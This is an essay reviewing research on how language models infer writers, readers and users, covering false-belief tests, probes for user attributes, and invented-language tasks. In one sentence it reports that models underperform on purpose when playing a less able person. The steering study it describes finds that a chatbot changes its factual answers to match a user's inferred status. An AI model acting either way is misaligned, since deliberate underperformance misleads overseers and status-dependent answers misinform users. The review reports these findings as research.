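Writers also choose their words to suit the reader. A physicist explaining why the sky is blue might write "because blue light bounces around in the air" to a six-year-old and "because blue light scatters more strongly" to an atmospheric scientist, though the physicist knows the same things in both cases.

To put invented numbers on this, let the probability of "bounces" after "blue light" be 0.8 in letters to children and 0.02 in notes to specialists. A model that considers both readers equally likely gives "bounces" a probability of 0.41, so the word costs it 1.29 bits. If a friendly opening line makes a child nine times as likely as a specialist, the probability becomes

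(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

and the cost falls to 0.47 bits. What counts is the reader the physicist has in mind. If the child's mother, also a physicist, opens the letter first, its wording stays the same.

A model could save most of those bits without representing a reader, by learning that simple words tend to occur together. Representing the reader helps more with predicting what the writer leaves out. If the child's last letter mentioned learning about molecules at school, the physicist can use the word "molecule" without explaining it, which a rule about simple and difficult words wouldn't predict.

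Characters, writers, readers and users are easy to confuse. In a detective story, the butler may believe something the novelist knows is false, and the novelist chooses what to reveal so that the reader doesn't guess the ending too soon. A chatbot also has a user, who writes part of the conversation and reads the rest. A model might represent characters well and users badly, or the reverse, and the best-known tests cover only characters.

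### An encyclopaedia by unreliable authors

Andreas tested the argument about writers on an imaginary encyclopaedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, A, and some believe another set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each group writes a third of the articles, and no article names its writer.

Suppose the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. The first statement is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from A, the author can't be someone who believes only B, and is twice as likely to believe only A as to believe everything. The next statement then comes from A with a probability of

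(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6

After five statements in a row from A, this rises to 65/66. A model that ignored the author would still have a loss of 1 bit when predicting which set comes next, while a model that tracked the author would have a loss of about 0.02 bits.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. A linear probe identified the type of author from the network's activity at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. If each statement is one token, this is about the best possible score, because in 2 per cent of articles the author believes everything but has drawn the first five statements from only one set. When Andreas started the network with the average activity from A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

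Andreas calls the hidden variable the "author", but the network would have learned the same thing if the articles had come from three machines, or from one person writing on three subjects. The experiment shows that a predictor can infer what the statements in a document have in common, but not that it represents anything specific to minds.

Andreas also describes a larger experiment, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. Here too, the unit might represent the reviewer's opinion or just the tone of the text.

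One of Andreas's examples does involve model size. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained the facts needed to answer the questions. These results make sense if larger models are better at predicting what a typical writer would say, including the mistakes. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* likewise reports that models perform below their ability when they play a less able person.

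### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. A standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue. In one example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside it. A model passes if it predicts that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

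In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such tasks to several models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) then made small changes to the stories. In each version below, Sam has no good reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it.

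| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. When the story of the transparent bag ended with what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5's top answer was "popcorn", but an accidental double space in the prompt changed it to "chocolate".

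Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average score. A machine that can do 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. But not all the changes were equally fair. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would think the cat was still in the basket. However, the story also stated that neither man knew what had happened while they were away, which could suggest that Mark didn't know about the move either.

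Kosinski made the test stricter in response to criticism. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task has eight scenarios, six of which give the character a true belief, and a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve it. The older versions of GPT-3 solved no tasks, the last GPT-3 version and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. All-or-nothing scores like these exaggerate the differences between models, but GPT-4 did handle some changes like Ullman's. When a cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6 per cent of the time.

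Some of the earlier failures had more to do with understanding transparent containers than with reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that stating such implications outright removes many of the errors. This is only a partial defence of the models, since working out what people believe depends heavily on knowing what they can see.

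### Later tests

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker unintentionally offends someone, for example by criticising curtains without knowing that the host has just chosen them. The faux pas test was the only one on which LLaMA2 did better than people.

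Follow-up experiments reversed the obvious conclusion that LLaMA2 understood faux pas better than GPT-4. LLaMA2 seemed biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to it. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, and recommended that researchers rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as they do when testing animals.

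One way to make memorised answers less useful is to have the model bring about a belief instead of describing one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* does this by having models plan and act so that another character ends up with a particular belief. On the tasks that required a false belief, the statistics in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) imply these success rates:

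| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku | 0% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. It does show that models of the same generation differed widely. Sonnet 4.5 also beat Opus 4.1, which belongs to Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so size can't have been the only factor.

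*OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can explicitly set out the beliefs in a story. It includes several pairs of open models, each from a single developer. On one of its measures for false-belief stories, the larger model in a pair was not reliably better. Qwen3 scored 51 at both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, Llama scored 55 at 8 billion and 59 at 70 billion, and Mistral's models scored 86 at 24 billion and 80 at 123 billion. The Llama and Mistral pairs may also differ in training, so these results are weak evidence for or against an effect of size.

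### Beliefs and out-of-date photographs

A model could answer correctly about Sam with or without special machinery for beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for such machinery, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the middle layers, they found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation, such as a character's belief, differs from the current state of the world.

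The same pattern appeared in stories about photographs. If someone photographs a cat in a basket and the cat then moves to a box, the photograph is out of date, much as an absent person's belief would be. The pattern also appeared in tasks without natural language, including some about aliasing, which in programming means that two names refer to the same data. The model has to work out whether a change made under one name also affects the other.

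This is good evidence of abstraction, because the mechanism applies to very different material. It is weaker evidence that the models represent minds, since part of what looks like reasoning about beliefs is a general method for tracking outdated information. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have machinery specific to beliefs. They ran selected analyses on a 27-billion-parameter model from another family, which isn't enough to show how the mechanism changes with size.

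### What a chatbot represents about its user

In false-belief tests, the text describes the characters' situations, but a chatbot usually has to infer facts about its user from indirect clues. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters.

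Researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations while playing users with known attributes. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the activity at that sentence's last token. The probes identified the users' attributes with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

*How High Is 0.6?* found that a simple classifier using only words and short letter sequences from the same conversations could do about as well.

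| Attribute | Probe on the chatbot's activity | Classifier using only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The models playing the users had been told to make each attribute show, so the wording revealed it. Some of the cues were also specific to the writing model's style, since a classifier fitted to GPT-3.5's conversations was only 76 to 90 per cent accurate on the Llama model's. The high probe scores therefore can't establish whether the chatbot builds a model of its user.

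The interventions are better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence, and pushed the chatbot's activity along these probes' directions. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions and got two answers to each, one with the activity pushed towards, say, old age and the other towards adolescence. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the attributes 93 to 100 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The original probes were better at reading the attributes, but their directions worked less well for changing the answers, with success rates of 80 to 93 per cent.

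The effects extended to the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. The chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed its internal activity towards the pattern for a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

So something that varies with the user's apparent status affects what the chatbot says about the world. But the direction might represent poverty as a topic instead of the user's poverty. A conversation in which a rich user asks about a poor character would help separate the two, because the direction should indicate wealth if it represents the user and poverty if it represents the topic. The study used one model size and examined the model only after it had been trained on conversations, so it can't show whether larger models represent their users better or whether the representation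 existed before that training.

### Following instructions in an invented language

A chatbot also has to infer what its user wants, and sometimes the user wants text that is very unlike anything in the training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (September 2026) used such requests to test the view that a model's output depends only on surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages to several models without giving any examples of correct output. A search of eight training datasets for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts.

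The clearest experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The researchers asked models for an ordinary story, then for an English story with a list of the rare pairs in the prompt, and then for a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models mainly repeated the letters in the prompt, the last two requests should have had similar effects.

| Model | Ordinary story | English story, pairs listed | Story in the new language |
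|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, reasoning before it answers | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figures are the typical share of rare pairs in the output. For the first three models, the researchers calculated this share after removing everything but the story. The purpose of the list mattered far more to these models' output than its presence. Surface patterns still had some influence, since listing the pairs slightly increased their use in every model. Llama's output for the new language did not differ reliably from its output when the pairs were only listed.

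In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb. They chose less closely related verbs when the prompt emphasised that the added verb and the main verb should have unrelated meanings. Verbs that occur near each other in English usually have related meanings, so this request goes against a common pattern in the training text.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. In one task, an ending such as "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending would give the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but copying fragments of the prompt could also achieve this. Another translation task ruled out such copying by requiring symbols that did not appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 typically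 scored 0.65 when it reasoned first, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes got the whole translation right.

The results are strong evidence against the view that language models in general can only reproduce surface patterns. Statistics about which words occur near each other don't explain how Qwen3 could translate into an unfamiliar set of symbols from a description alone. The results are much weaker evidence that training on next-token prediction is enough for a model to do more than reproduce surface patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even for base models, but Llama, the only base model they tested, did worst. Its failures may be partly due to the test, because the prompts were instructions and base models are trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. The study also looked only at outputs, so it doesn't show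 what kind of representation produced the successful ones.

### Size or later training?

*Making sense of transformer success* interprets Kosinski's results as evidence of a size threshold. According to the paper, models with fewer than 100 billion parameters have no theory of mind, GPT-3.5, with 175 billion, is like a three-year-old, and GPT-4, with over a trillion, is like a seven-year-old. But the original GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters, and it solved none of the revised tasks, while GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent. On those figures, something other than the number of parameters must explain the improvement. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's review, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), concludes that size, later training and examples in the prompt all seem to affect scores.

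In the tests with the invented languages, Qwen3's typical score on the hardest translation was 0.65 when it reasoned before answering and no more than 0.06 when it did not, though the model had the same 32 billion parameters in both cases. Developers train models to reason this way after the first stage of training, so a large difference in apparent abstraction can come from how a model uses what it has learned.

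*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these effects. The researchers tested 41 open models, including base models and models further trained to follow instructions. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is either present or away. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" after "David thinks the wine is in the". This requires only next-word prediction, so base models could take the same test as the others.

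The models averaged 56 per cent accuracy and the best reached 74.5 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent for people. When the researchers considered parameters, training text and instruction training together, only the number of parameters had a clear effect. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. Rephrasing the test as a question raised the accuracy of the instruction-trained models by only about 3 points.

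This is the best evidence that size itself helps models track characters' beliefs, but the three factors together explained less than half of the variation in accuracy. Models with 13 billion parameters scored best, and models with around 70 billion did no better in a separate test. Trott and colleagues also didn't include each model's loss as a factor, so the benefit of size may come from better prediction, which would fit the prediction account.

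Larger models also responded more strongly to a cue in the wording. Both people and models were more likely to choose the wine's old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a phrase about where David looks for it. English speakers often use "thinks" when a belief may be false, so a model could learn this cue without working out what David knows. The wording affected people about as much as it affected the average model. But people's answers depended more than any model's on whether David had seen Marta move the wine.
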